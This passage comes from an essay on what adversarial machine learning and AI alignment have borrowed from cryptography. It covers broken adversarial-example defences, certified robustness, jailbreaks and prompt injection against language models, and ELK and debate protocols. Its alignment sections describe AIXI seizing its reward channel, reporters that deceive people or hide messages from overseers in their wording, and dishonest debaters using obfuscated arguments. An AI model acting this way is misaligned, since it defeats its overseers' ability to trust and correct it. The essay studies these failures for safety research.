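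Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the bounded threat model is highly limited, but defend it as an exercise because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. They also give a reason to study attackers even where none exist. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but someone looking for it may find it quickly.

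### Broken defences and better tests

Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the network's error. The attacker uses it to adjust the image in small steps until the network's label changes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. Their designers claimed that all nine resisted an attacker who knew everything about the network.

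Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by transforming the picture at random before the network processed it. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Athalye and his colleagues estimated a usable gradient by other means. Within the limits each paper had set, they reduced accuracy to zero for four of the seven defences and below 10 per cent for two more. The remaining defence kept 55 per cent accuracy. Evans compares defences that stop only one version of an attack to Enigma's plugboard, which Rejewski could ignore when he catalogued loop lengths.

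The other two defences used adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. The better one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit. It labelled about 87 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95 per cent for an ordinary network.

Carlini and his colleagues turned this experience into rules for testing. A designer must state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works. Following Kerckhoffs, the designer must also assume that the attacker knows the defence. The defence may rely on a secret only if the designer can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A fixed random number added to every output would fail the second condition,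 since an attacker could find it by subtraction. Critics, in turn, must test the claim that the designer made. If a paper claims that its defence resists changes up to a distance of 1.5, an attack that uses a different measure of distance may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

The most important rule is to use adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and his colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended network.

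Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defences with an attack adapted to an earlier one, without asking how to change it for their own. The problem continued after 2020. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, Carlini describes a defence from a top security conference. Its network labelled 92 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the designers' own attack appeared to raise its accuracy. They should have realised from this that something was wrong with the test. Carlini changed one character in their program, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

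The field clearly meets one condition for learning from breaks, which is that people can agree when a break has occurred. Anyone can feed an altered picture to the network and check whether the network misclassifies it. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks on their defences worked, and the other did not reply.

What researchers learned from the breaks is less encouraging. In his 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini defines progress as learning something new, whether or not networks become more robust. His lessons from broken defences include useless gradients, the choice of what an attack should maximise, and the way examples transfer between networks. These lessons help people test a defence but are little help in building one. Differential cryptanalysis had helped cipher designers do both, since the calculation that measured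 an attack also gave the number of rounds they needed.

### What a certificate guarantees

Carlini names two kinds of progress in the 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. Researchers who try hard now know how to test a defence properly, and they can certify robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. He says the second result surprised him most.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular picture can alter its label. Randomised smoothing is the method that works for large photographs. A computer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, has the network label them, and chooses the most common label.

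Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that 84 per cent of the noisy copies get the label "cat". An attacker who alters the picture shifts the whole cloud of copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the "cat" copies from the rest, and he pushes straight towards it. If 84 per cent of a bell curve lies on one side of a boundary, the boundary is one standard deviation from the centre. He must therefore move the picture a distance of 0.5 before "cat" loses its majority. In general, the label is safe for any change smaller than

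R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of copies with the winning label, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre at which the boundary must lie. The computer can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance (typically one in a thousand).

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have a large enough R. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. Unlike a cryptographic reduction, the proof does not assume that any problem is hard, so it holds against unlimited computing power, as Shannon's proof does.

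The certificate covers only very small changes, however. In 2022 Carlini and several colleagues certified 71 per cent of ImageNet test pictures against changes up to a distance of 0.5. Such a picture has about 150,000 values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each value by about a third of one brightness step. The certificate does not cover larger changes, including rotations that exceed this distance. The improvement came from using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labelled the copies, and it owed little to the cycle of broken defences.

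For the harder limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certificates in 2022 covered about 40 per cent of pictures, and the network involved labelled only a little over half of the unaltered pictures correctly. Accuracy under the best general attacks is higher, at about 66 per cent for the leading network at the end of 2020 and about 74 per cent for one of the leading networks in 2024. Carlini calls this a plateau, which is slightly harsh, but progress had slowed.

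### The comparison with AES

In his 2022 slides, Carlini compares this record with that of symmetric cryptography. He writes that AES was "basically perfect" after less than six years, whereas after more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

The figure for AES depends on the starting date. Its designers submitted it in 1998, five years after Matsui published linear cryptanalysis but more than twenty after the adoption of DES. Work on attacking machine learning also began earlier than the comparison suggests, since researchers were studying how to fool spam filters by 2004. Counting from the earlier dates makes both fields look slower, but they still differ in what they achieved. The designers of AES could prove a limit on how well the main known attacks could work, and nobody can prove much of that kind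 for a large image classifier.

In an earlier talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) asked whether machine learning was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. He thought it was further behind. He also compared the attacker's chance of success in three fields, crediting the idea to Evans.

| Field | Chance of success against a good design | Chance at which people call it broken |
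|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

These are illustrations rather than measurements. In the last row, a good defence fails on half of the pictures and a broken one fails on all of them, and a cryptographer would reject both.

Carlini concluded that the field was like cryptography before Shannon. He also showed two altered pictures at the same measured distance from an original, presumably to show that distance is a poor guide to what people see. The comparison to cryptography before Shannon fits that problem better than it fits the bounded model, which has an exact definition of security and some proofs that it is met. Researchers still lack a definition that captures what users of a classifier want.

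### Why classifiers improved more slowly

Poor testing explains many of the false claims, and it may reflect how the field publishes. Rival teams attacked the AES candidates before NIST chose one, whereas a machine learning conference usually accepts a defence before other researchers attack it. But better testing only removes defences that never worked. Poor testing does not explain why networks that survived careful tests improved so slowly.

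One likely reason is that nobody designs the function a network computes. Daemen and Rijmen chose each component of AES so that they could count active S-boxes. Szegedy and his colleagues noted in 2013 that training finds a network's computation automatically, which makes it hard to interpret. A designer who learns of a weakness therefore has no component to replace and usually has to retrain the network and test it again.

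Retraining a model against one attack may also leave it open to many others. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini recalls an experiment in which researchers found the most effective direction for changing a picture, ruled it out, found the next best, and kept going until they had dozens of independent directions that worked. The proof for AES avoids this problem by covering every four-round trail at once.

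Making a network more robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Carlini favours an explanation from Madry's group, that adversarial changes often exploit real patterns which people ignore. The fine texture of fur, for example, may separate dogs from cats very reliably, so a network trained only to separate them is likely to use it. But an attacker can alter the texture without altering the animal's shape. Training the network not to use texture makes it harder to fool but deprives it of a good clue on ordinary pictures. Cipher designers don't face this conflict, because they can scramble a message as thoroughly as they like, provided that the key's owner can reverse the process.

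Finally, cipher designers can gain a large margin of security by adding a few rounds, which makes a differential attack far harder and slows the cipher only slightly. Designers of classifiers have no comparable method. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and estimated how robust accuracy grows with computing power. They predicted that it would level off near 90 per cent, and that getting close to that level would take an impractical amount of computing. People did not do much better than 90 per cent on the altered pictures, some of which no longer clearly showed the original object. Part of the remaining gap therefore exists because the attack model permits some changes that it should exclude.

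### How language models blurred the attack model

Many of the same researchers later turned to large language models, where they no longer had a clear attack model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safety training. A wrong image label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even a harmless one. An attacker who alters an image must keep it close to the original, but a jailbreak can use any prompt, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Some threat models also let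 the attacker retrain the language model. A few successes are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt, but researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

Defences for language models are also harder to test than those for image classifiers. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot adjust it smoothly along a gradient, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works. Companies also update their models without notice, which prevents others from repeating an experiment. In 2025, researchers re-evaluated published language-model defences and again found that most failed against attacks adapted to them.

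Some problems remain fairly well defined. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. If the instructions tell the model to send an email, anyone can check whether it sent one. The range of possible attacks is unlimited, but people can agree on what counts as success.

Rando and his colleagues accept that newer models may be better at resisting ordinary misuse, but see little improvement against a determined attacker. They also consider the reply that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. For scientific work, they recommend small, formal problems on which people can measure progress. They acknowledge that one such problem, the bounded-perturbation model, remains largely unsolved after a decade.

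## How alignment researchers took up the comparison, 2015 to 2026

Alignment researchers began by borrowing a warning from cryptography. In 1998 Schneier told amateur cipher designers that anyone, from a beginner to the best cryptographer, can invent a cipher they cannot break themselves. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, designed such a cipher as a student in the early 1970s. He added a stream of pseudorandom numbers to his messages and believed that no intelligence agency could read the result. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks as a codebreaking exercise. Schneier concluded that a designer's claim that a system is secure means little unless the designer has broken other people's systems.

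### Schneier's test on Arbital

Arbital was an explanatory website of the 2010s. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote many of its pages on alignment. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* advises people who want to prove their competence in alignment to find technically demonstrable flaws in existing proposals before trying to solve whole problems. The page belongs to a group on the "AI safety mindset", the habit of asking how a design could fail.

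MIRI gave its recruits an exercise of this kind. A new researcher had to write a short program that would either do something useful or destroy the world if run on an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. Senior staff then argued about what the program would really do.

One flaw that alignment researchers admired was in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that always takes the actions that bring it the most reward. No real computer could run it. Hutter imagined that the agent's owners would control the reward, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the reward channel. Hutter had specified AIXI completely, so nobody could reply that he had meant something else.

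One commenter on the Arbital page objected that the advice does not fit modern cryptography, except perhaps cipher design. "We couldn't break it" is generally the best result anyone can hope for with a cipher, but the commenter thought researchers could say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. Another commenter answered that people in computer security win great prestige by breaking widely used systems, and that both security and cryptography begin with learning how to break things. The two were partly addressing different questions, since the first was discussing what makes a scheme trustworthy and the second how a person shows competence.

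Some cryptographers agree with the first commenter. In the 2013 blog post *Cryptography is a science, not engineering*, the programmer Colin Percival argues that writing programs to attack ciphers was good training in the 1990s, when the ciphers in use had many weaknesses, but that students now learn the subject best from mathematical proofs. In *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), the theorist Luca Trevisan points out that even schemes that were proved secure but are too slow to use have led to general design rules, such as the rule that public-key encryption must be randomized.

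The objection is only half right about cryptography. A designer with a reduction can name the problem an attacker would have to solve. But people believe factoring and lattice problems are hard because many have tried and failed to solve them, so the designer still relies on "we couldn't break it", applied to the problem instead of the scheme. No alignment proposal had a comparable proof when the commenter wrote, so the claim that researchers could say much more was a forecast.

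### Security mindset

Yudkowsky developed the comparison in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Coral begins with a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, with about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, random inputs would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might construct one. Coral adds that the search matters more than the attacker, because any process that searches for unusual states can find the ones the designer overlooked. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI system to be such a process even if nobody intends it to attack anything.

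Amber wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks why she doesn't hide seven keys in seven places. The extra keys would add little, because an attacker who has found the first two can probably read the whole disk. Coral calls Amber's approach "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. She would instead stop storing passwords. The computer would keep only a hash of each one, and at login it would hash what the user types and compare the two hashes. A thief who copies the file cannot log in with the hashes, so Coral's design, unlike Amber's, does not depend on the disk being unreadable.

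Yudkowsky regards removing an assumption as a rarer skill than blocking an attack. His character Coral imagines an amateur who applies twenty codes of his own in sequence, sure that at least one will hold, and says an NSA intern would break them all in an afternoon. Other amateurs cannot imagine an attacker. They XOR their data with a repeated password, and when asked what could go wrong, they worry that the user might lose the password. This method is a binary form of the Vigenère cipher, and Kasiski published a solution to that cipher in 1863.

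Coral suggests writing down the assumptions behind a system's security in neutral terms. "Nobody can guess the password" only restates the hope, so she replaces it with two claims. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes guessing it like guessing a random choice among 2^50. The second is that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. This second claim assumes that the system refuses guesses less than a second apart on the same connection, that an attacker gives up within a month, and that he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These limits allow about 780 billion guesses, which gives him at most one chance in 1,400 of guessing the password.

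Once Coral has stated the assumptions, a critic can see that they cover only an attacker who has to log in. An attacker who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on his own computer without the one-second delay. At a billion guesses a second, he could try all 2^50 possibilities in thirteen days.

Yudkowsky then steps out of the dialogue to apply this approach to AI. Someone had told him that an AI system left running overnight was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast. He replied that a safe design should not depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, if it exceeds a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the changes. It should also use only methods that its operator has approved, because an operator who instead has to forbid dangerous methods may react too slowly.

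He found it much harder to write down assumptions about AI than about passwords. He tried assuming that a given training procedure will reach only networks in some region Q with properties P, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. He admitted that this still needed to be broken down into simpler claims. Q and P are only placeholders, without the numbers that Coral could put on every assumption about passwords.

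In a sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber asks about a system so new that its designers would have to invent their own best practices. Coral thinks an ordinarily paranoid programmer might manage a very simple internet service by looking up the usual defences and using existing software, but the designers of a new kind of system have no usual defences to look up.

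The dialogues are weak evidence. Coral says that people without the deeper skill always fail to secure a complex system, and that people with it sometimes fail too. She also says that the skill is hard to describe and perhaps partly innate. If it can be recognised only by success, hardly any outcome could count against her claim. The researcher Quintin Pope has since disputed whether intuitions from computer security apply to machine learning at all. Writing down assumptions does not depend on any special talent, and it lets critics attack the assumptions one at a time, as they can with a cryptographic proof.

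### A round of builder and breaker

Paul Christiano, who had compared his method to early modern cryptography, turned the search for flaws into a procedure. In the first round of the vault game, he and his colleagues have a weak AI run the vault to make the training scenes easy. The AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices.

In the breaker's test case, the model uses a separate variable to record what is at each point in space, while people use a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The builder hopes that training will produce a "direct translator", which finds the diamond among the model's points and puts its location into human terms. The breaker's alternative is a "human simulator", which takes only the actions and the video from the model and works out what a person who saw them would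 believe.

| Scene | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond in place | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond in place | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The training scenes resemble the first two rows, so both reporters get perfect scores. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies it. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models will be much messier than this one, but they see no reason why a sound method should work on a messy model and fail on a tidy one.

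Among cryptographic breaks, Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol is the fairest comparison, because it also takes little computation and can be described as a short series of steps leading to a failure.

| Part | Lowe's attack | The vault counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Seven fully specified messages | An outline of a training method, with no particular model or data |
| Attack | Steps that a dishonest user can take | A reporter that fits the training data but misleads people about hard scenes |
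| Witness | A list of messages that anyone can check | An argument that two reporters answer alike in training |
| Lesson | Name the participants when a message's meaning depends on them | Questions that people can already answer do not separate honesty from imitation |

The lessons are comparable, since both apply to many designs besides the one that failed, but the attacks differ more. Lowe's intruder chooses his own steps, so if the attack is possible, he can carry it out. Nobody chooses which reporter training settles on among the many that fit the data, and Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which one it will be. Their counterexample shows that the method does not rule out a human simulator, but not that using the method would produce one.

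Shoup's objection to the proof of OAEP is a closer parallel. He described a case that the proof did not cover, but he had no attack on OAEP with RSA, and that combination was later proved secure using known properties of RSA. A proof that training favors the direct translator could similarly save the builder's proposal, but nobody understands training as well as RSA. Other researchers have tried to give alignment a formal attack model.

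### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that would survive its published counterexamples. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It sorted most of the proposals by the counterexample that defeated them.

One group wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. This should disadvantage a human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. The counterexample is a dishonest reporter that varies its answers by picking at random among the stories that fit the video, using the model's internal state as its source of randomness.

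A second group proposed looking inside the reporter for signs that it was predicting human beliefs, for example by testing whether another program could use its calculations to predict what people would do. The center replied that a human simulator would pass this test if it were obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it behaved exactly as before but other people could learn almost nothing from its code. Many cryptographers think programs can be obfuscated in this way.

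Others proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with a task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. A dishonest reporter could earn the reward by hiding information in its choice of words. Some entrants therefore stripped out the wording and required consistent answers. The center replied that a reporter might still hide a message in its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon.

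The center graded these counterexamples. It thought that hiding information in the wording would almost always be possible, so proposals that failed against this counterexample received only an honourable mention. Proposals that failed only against the version with consistent answers won prizes, because that version required a further pessimistic assumption about the world. This grading roughly resembles cryptanalysts' practice of stating the resources an attack requires.

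The contest gives some support to the hope that researchers can learn more than one lesson from each alignment failure, because a handful of counterexamples ruled out most of the entries. But the center both wrote the counterexamples and judged whether they succeeded. It acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. One group of winning proposals compressed the model's internal state before passing it to the reporter. The center described a possible failure for these proposals but could not say whether a computer could feasibly behave that way, and a cryptanalyst would not yet count such a result as a break.

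### Clarification or distraction

Abram Demski, one of the prizewinners, thinks the game mainly helps by making people's ideas clearer. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* he describes the builder and breaker as colleagues, one trying not to miss good plans and the other trying not to let bad ones through. A helpful breaker attacks a proposal's central idea, so that one counterexample rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only a small technical fault, the builder should be encouraged, because the general idea has probably survived. When the players keep using words such as "agent" and "values" but cannot define them, the game has also shown which concepts researchers are confused about and should work on next.

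Demski warns against reading a breaker's stories as predictions. Someone new to the field might conclude that researchers expect every system trained by rewards to seize control of its rewards, as AIXI would. The breaker claims only that rewards alone cannot rule out a system that pursues only reward, because it can behave identically in training to one that shares its trainers' goals.

He also relaxes Christiano's rule that any counterexample counts, however improbable. A builder may argue for a plan that will probably work, as long as the builder states the probabilities. Suppose a plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads. All ten will land tails about one time in a thousand, which may be too often when the stakes are high. With a billion coins, the builder can ignore the chance that all of them land tails.

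Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, replied that the game leads people to rule out one approach after another because of speculative dangers, until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted set of solutions. He gave the example of a network that has learned about the world by imitation and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker would say that the network might learn to value the reward process instead of the diamond. Turner thought the first rewards would more likely strengthen whatever representation of diamonds the network already had, and that experiments could help settle the question. In his experience, people concluded from the breaker's story that simple reward training could not work, when they should have asked under what conditions it would.

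Demski answered that the builder can make Turner's argument or run the experiment, and that players who treat every counterexample as fatal are playing badly. Turner accepted that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about experiments. Demski doubted that tests on today's networks reveal much about far more capable ones, and compared relying on them to judging the land beyond a hill from the near side.

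Turner also complained that the breaker's story applies to any training signal, even a perfect one, so anyone who accepts it must conclude that no training signal is safe. He doubted that Demski believed this. Cryptographers face a similarly general attack, since trying every key defeats any cipher with a short enough key. They can deal with it by calculating how long the search would take and choosing a longer key. Breakers in alignment have no such calculation, so they cannot easily show which of their universal objections a designer may ignore.

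### Wei Dai and "clean attacks"

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, took a more pessimistic lesson from the field. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (November 2025), he recalls interning in the cryptography department of a large software company. Someone in another department had invented a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short secret into a long, random-looking sequence, and insisted on using it in a product. Dai's boss asked him to break it by predicting its future output from its past output. Dai had no experience with this kind of cryptanalysis but quickly found an attack, and the inventor switched to an established generator.

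Dai says such experiences are so common that everyone in cryptography soon learns how easily people become overconfident about their own ideas. This is why the profession has the rule "don't roll your own crypto". He would like alignment researchers to be as cautious about philosophy, especially metaethics, which concerns the nature of values. A researcher who assumes that moral truths exist independently of human opinion might design an AI system to discover and obey them. Dai thinks this would be disastrous if there are no such truths. He suspects that many designs depend on similar unstated assumptions.

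But Dai thinks a critic can rarely make a "clean attack" on a philosophical idea, meaning one that clearly shows the idea is wrong. Usually the critic can show only that it has an implausible consequence. Some people will then give up the idea, others will accept the consequence, and nothing compels either side to change its mind. Dai had often tried to persuade people this way and had almost always failed. Philosophy also has no equivalent of the established generator that the inventor could use instead.

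One reader replied that "don't roll your own crypto" is good advice for engineers but bad for cryptographers, who would never produce a new cipher if they followed it. Dai pointed to a footnote in which he had said people should keep inventing ideas but not build anything important on them without extensive review. Another reader asked what the analogy was, given that cryptography has libraries that nobody has broken and metaethics has no theory without serious objections. Dai answered that people are overconfident in both fields. Philosophers confidently hold positions that contradict one another, so many of them must be wrong.

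A commenter who had once worked in cryptography made a different comparison, between ciphers and ethical theories. Almost any cipher will do if nobody attacks it, and a bad ethical theory does little harm in everyday life, where most theories give similar advice. The theories differ in strange, high-stakes cases, the kind that a powerful AI system might bring about.

Another reader thought Dai was too kind to philosophers, and that most of them would not recognise a clean attack. He had once studied an essay claiming that nobody can think of an abstract idea, because anyone who tries to imagine "dog" in general imagines a particular dog. He told his professor that the claim defeats itself, because if people who think about abstract ideas are really thinking of a particular example of one, then at least one abstract idea exists. A defender of the essay could reply that imagining an example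 of something does not make it exist, as with unicorns. The reader thought his attack was decisive, but the professor just shrugged, which is the situation Dai had described.

Dai's claim is strongest for proposals that depend on disputed values. It fits AIXI badly, because Hutter had defined exactly what the agent would maximise, and Hay's objection followed from that definition. It also overrates cryptography, where a clean attack does not always change people's behaviour. The inventor of the generator conceded at once, but certificate authorities kept using MD5 for years after Wang published collisions.

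When a reader asked what people should do instead, Dai first suggested designing alignment methods that do not depend on controversial philosophy, and explaining why they would have acceptable results under each plausible position. This is Coral's method of removing assumptions. A critic could still dispute the explanation for any of the positions, but a method that failed under one of them would at least have a stated weakness.

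## Attempts to give alignment an attack model, 2018 to 2026

Players of the builder-breaker game rarely specify an attacker's goal, abilities and budget, as a cryptographer must, and they usually decide whether a breaker has won by discussing it. Some alignment researchers have tried to be more exact. Their work on debate, a way of training AI systems by having them argue, is the closest parallel to the history of a cryptographic protocol, because critics broke the first proposal and theorists then repaired it under stated assumptions.

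### The 2018 proposal

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works badly when an answer is too complicated to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested having two systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

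Irving and colleagues used the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last disputed point, rather than compare every destination. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They accepted that only experiments could show whether this was true in a given setting.

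They also drew on complexity theory. With two perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that came with a short proof.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. She then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second figure. Two more challenges bring her to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For primes up to 2^1000, Bob would need about a thousand challenges, and the judge would still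 only have to do some additions and test one number.

Bob can win only if he knows which half contains the lie, so he has to count the primes himself. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of, by the same Lagarias and Odlyzko who attacked knapsack ciphers, would take roughly 2^500 operations. The theorem therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes and that training leads to perfect play. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only". Under similarly generous assumptions, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can settle a problem at all, the number of bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

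### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but they could not find a way to stop one strategy that dishonest debaters could use.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but cannot say which without factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one divides the range again, and the honest debater faces the same difficulty.

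An honest debater could probably overcome the problem in this case by explaining to the judge that searching for factors is much harder than running the test. The physics questions in the experiments were more worrying. Debaters could build a long argument for a wrong answer from steps that each looked plausible, and an equally expert opponent could not find the faulty one. The argument as a whole did not look suspicious to a judge either. An honest debater may need an argument just as long, and the opponent can also insist that it contains a mistake somewhere.

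If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random finds the mistake in one debate out of a thousand. To tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, the judge would have to check most of the steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust only arguments that were short enough for them to check most of the steps, or robust enough to hold up unless many steps were wrong.

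The 2018 theorem was still true, because an unlimited debater can factor RSA-2048. But its guarantee no longer held once Barnes and Christiano changed an assumption about the participants, much as Lowe did when he attacked the Needham-Schroeder protocol. The failure they described was also more than hypothetical, since people could read the arguments that the strategy produced and try to find the flaw.

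### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the honest debater to a polynomial amount of work and allowed the dishonest one unlimited computing power. In their main protocol, the first debater writes out the entire argument, the second names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater no longer has to search for a hidden flaw, because each written step is simple enough to check. A dishonest debater can't just assert that a number has no factor below X, and would have to write out how every candidate was ruled out.

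This protocol works only if the debaters can write out the argument in full. The theorems cover answers that a patient person could have verified by reading the whole argument, but not answers that a system reaches by reasoning too long to write out in human terms.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers any yes-or-no question. The debaters can consult it too, which assumes that trained models can predict people's answers very accurately. Real people have to answer each time the judge consults it, but the number of these consultations does not grow with the length of the argument.

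A second version of the protocol lets the oracle give each answer with some probability, because people disagree. Suppose two systems are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the first excludes a study as flawed. It must state how likely a human rater is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75 per cent. If the second system objects, raters examine the study, and the first wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent.

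Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to them. If no probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a given conclusion must change by less than K × δ, for some number K. The number of ratings the judge needs then grows as K² but does not depend on the length of the argument.

That number can still be very large. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs

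192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

ratings of the one disputed step. A version of the proof that the three researchers checked in Lean uses different constants, and a more careful analysis might reduce the number a great deal. But like a loose reduction in cryptography, the theorem gives little idea of what a real user would have to pay.

The theorem shows that an honest debater can win. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues propose training the debaters against each other through self-play, but do not prove that this will lead to the honest strategy. They also leave open what happens if the human judges get some questions wrong.

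### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out loses much of the appeal of the original game, in which the debaters went straight to the disputed point. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to restore this directness without letting obfuscated arguments win.

Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but does not have to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a human to judge. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses points if she was wrong.

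Suppose Alice, a debater, supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims. One subclaim is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob rejects the conclusion but gives each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true. His position is consistent, because one false subclaim is enough to make the argument fail. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

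Bob can also treat an honest argument this way. If all 100 subclaims are true, he can still give each one a 99 per cent chance and reject the conclusion, and Alice can win only 0.01 points by correcting him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly.

Their example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove this majority. Bob would therefore have to give each favourable study a 25 per cent chance of being wrong to reject the conclusion, and an honest Alice could win 0.25 points by correcting him about one of them. The researchers measure stability by a number ρ. If each subclaim's probability changes by at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most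 ρ × ε. ρ is 4 for the drug studies and 100 for the chain of 100 subclaims.

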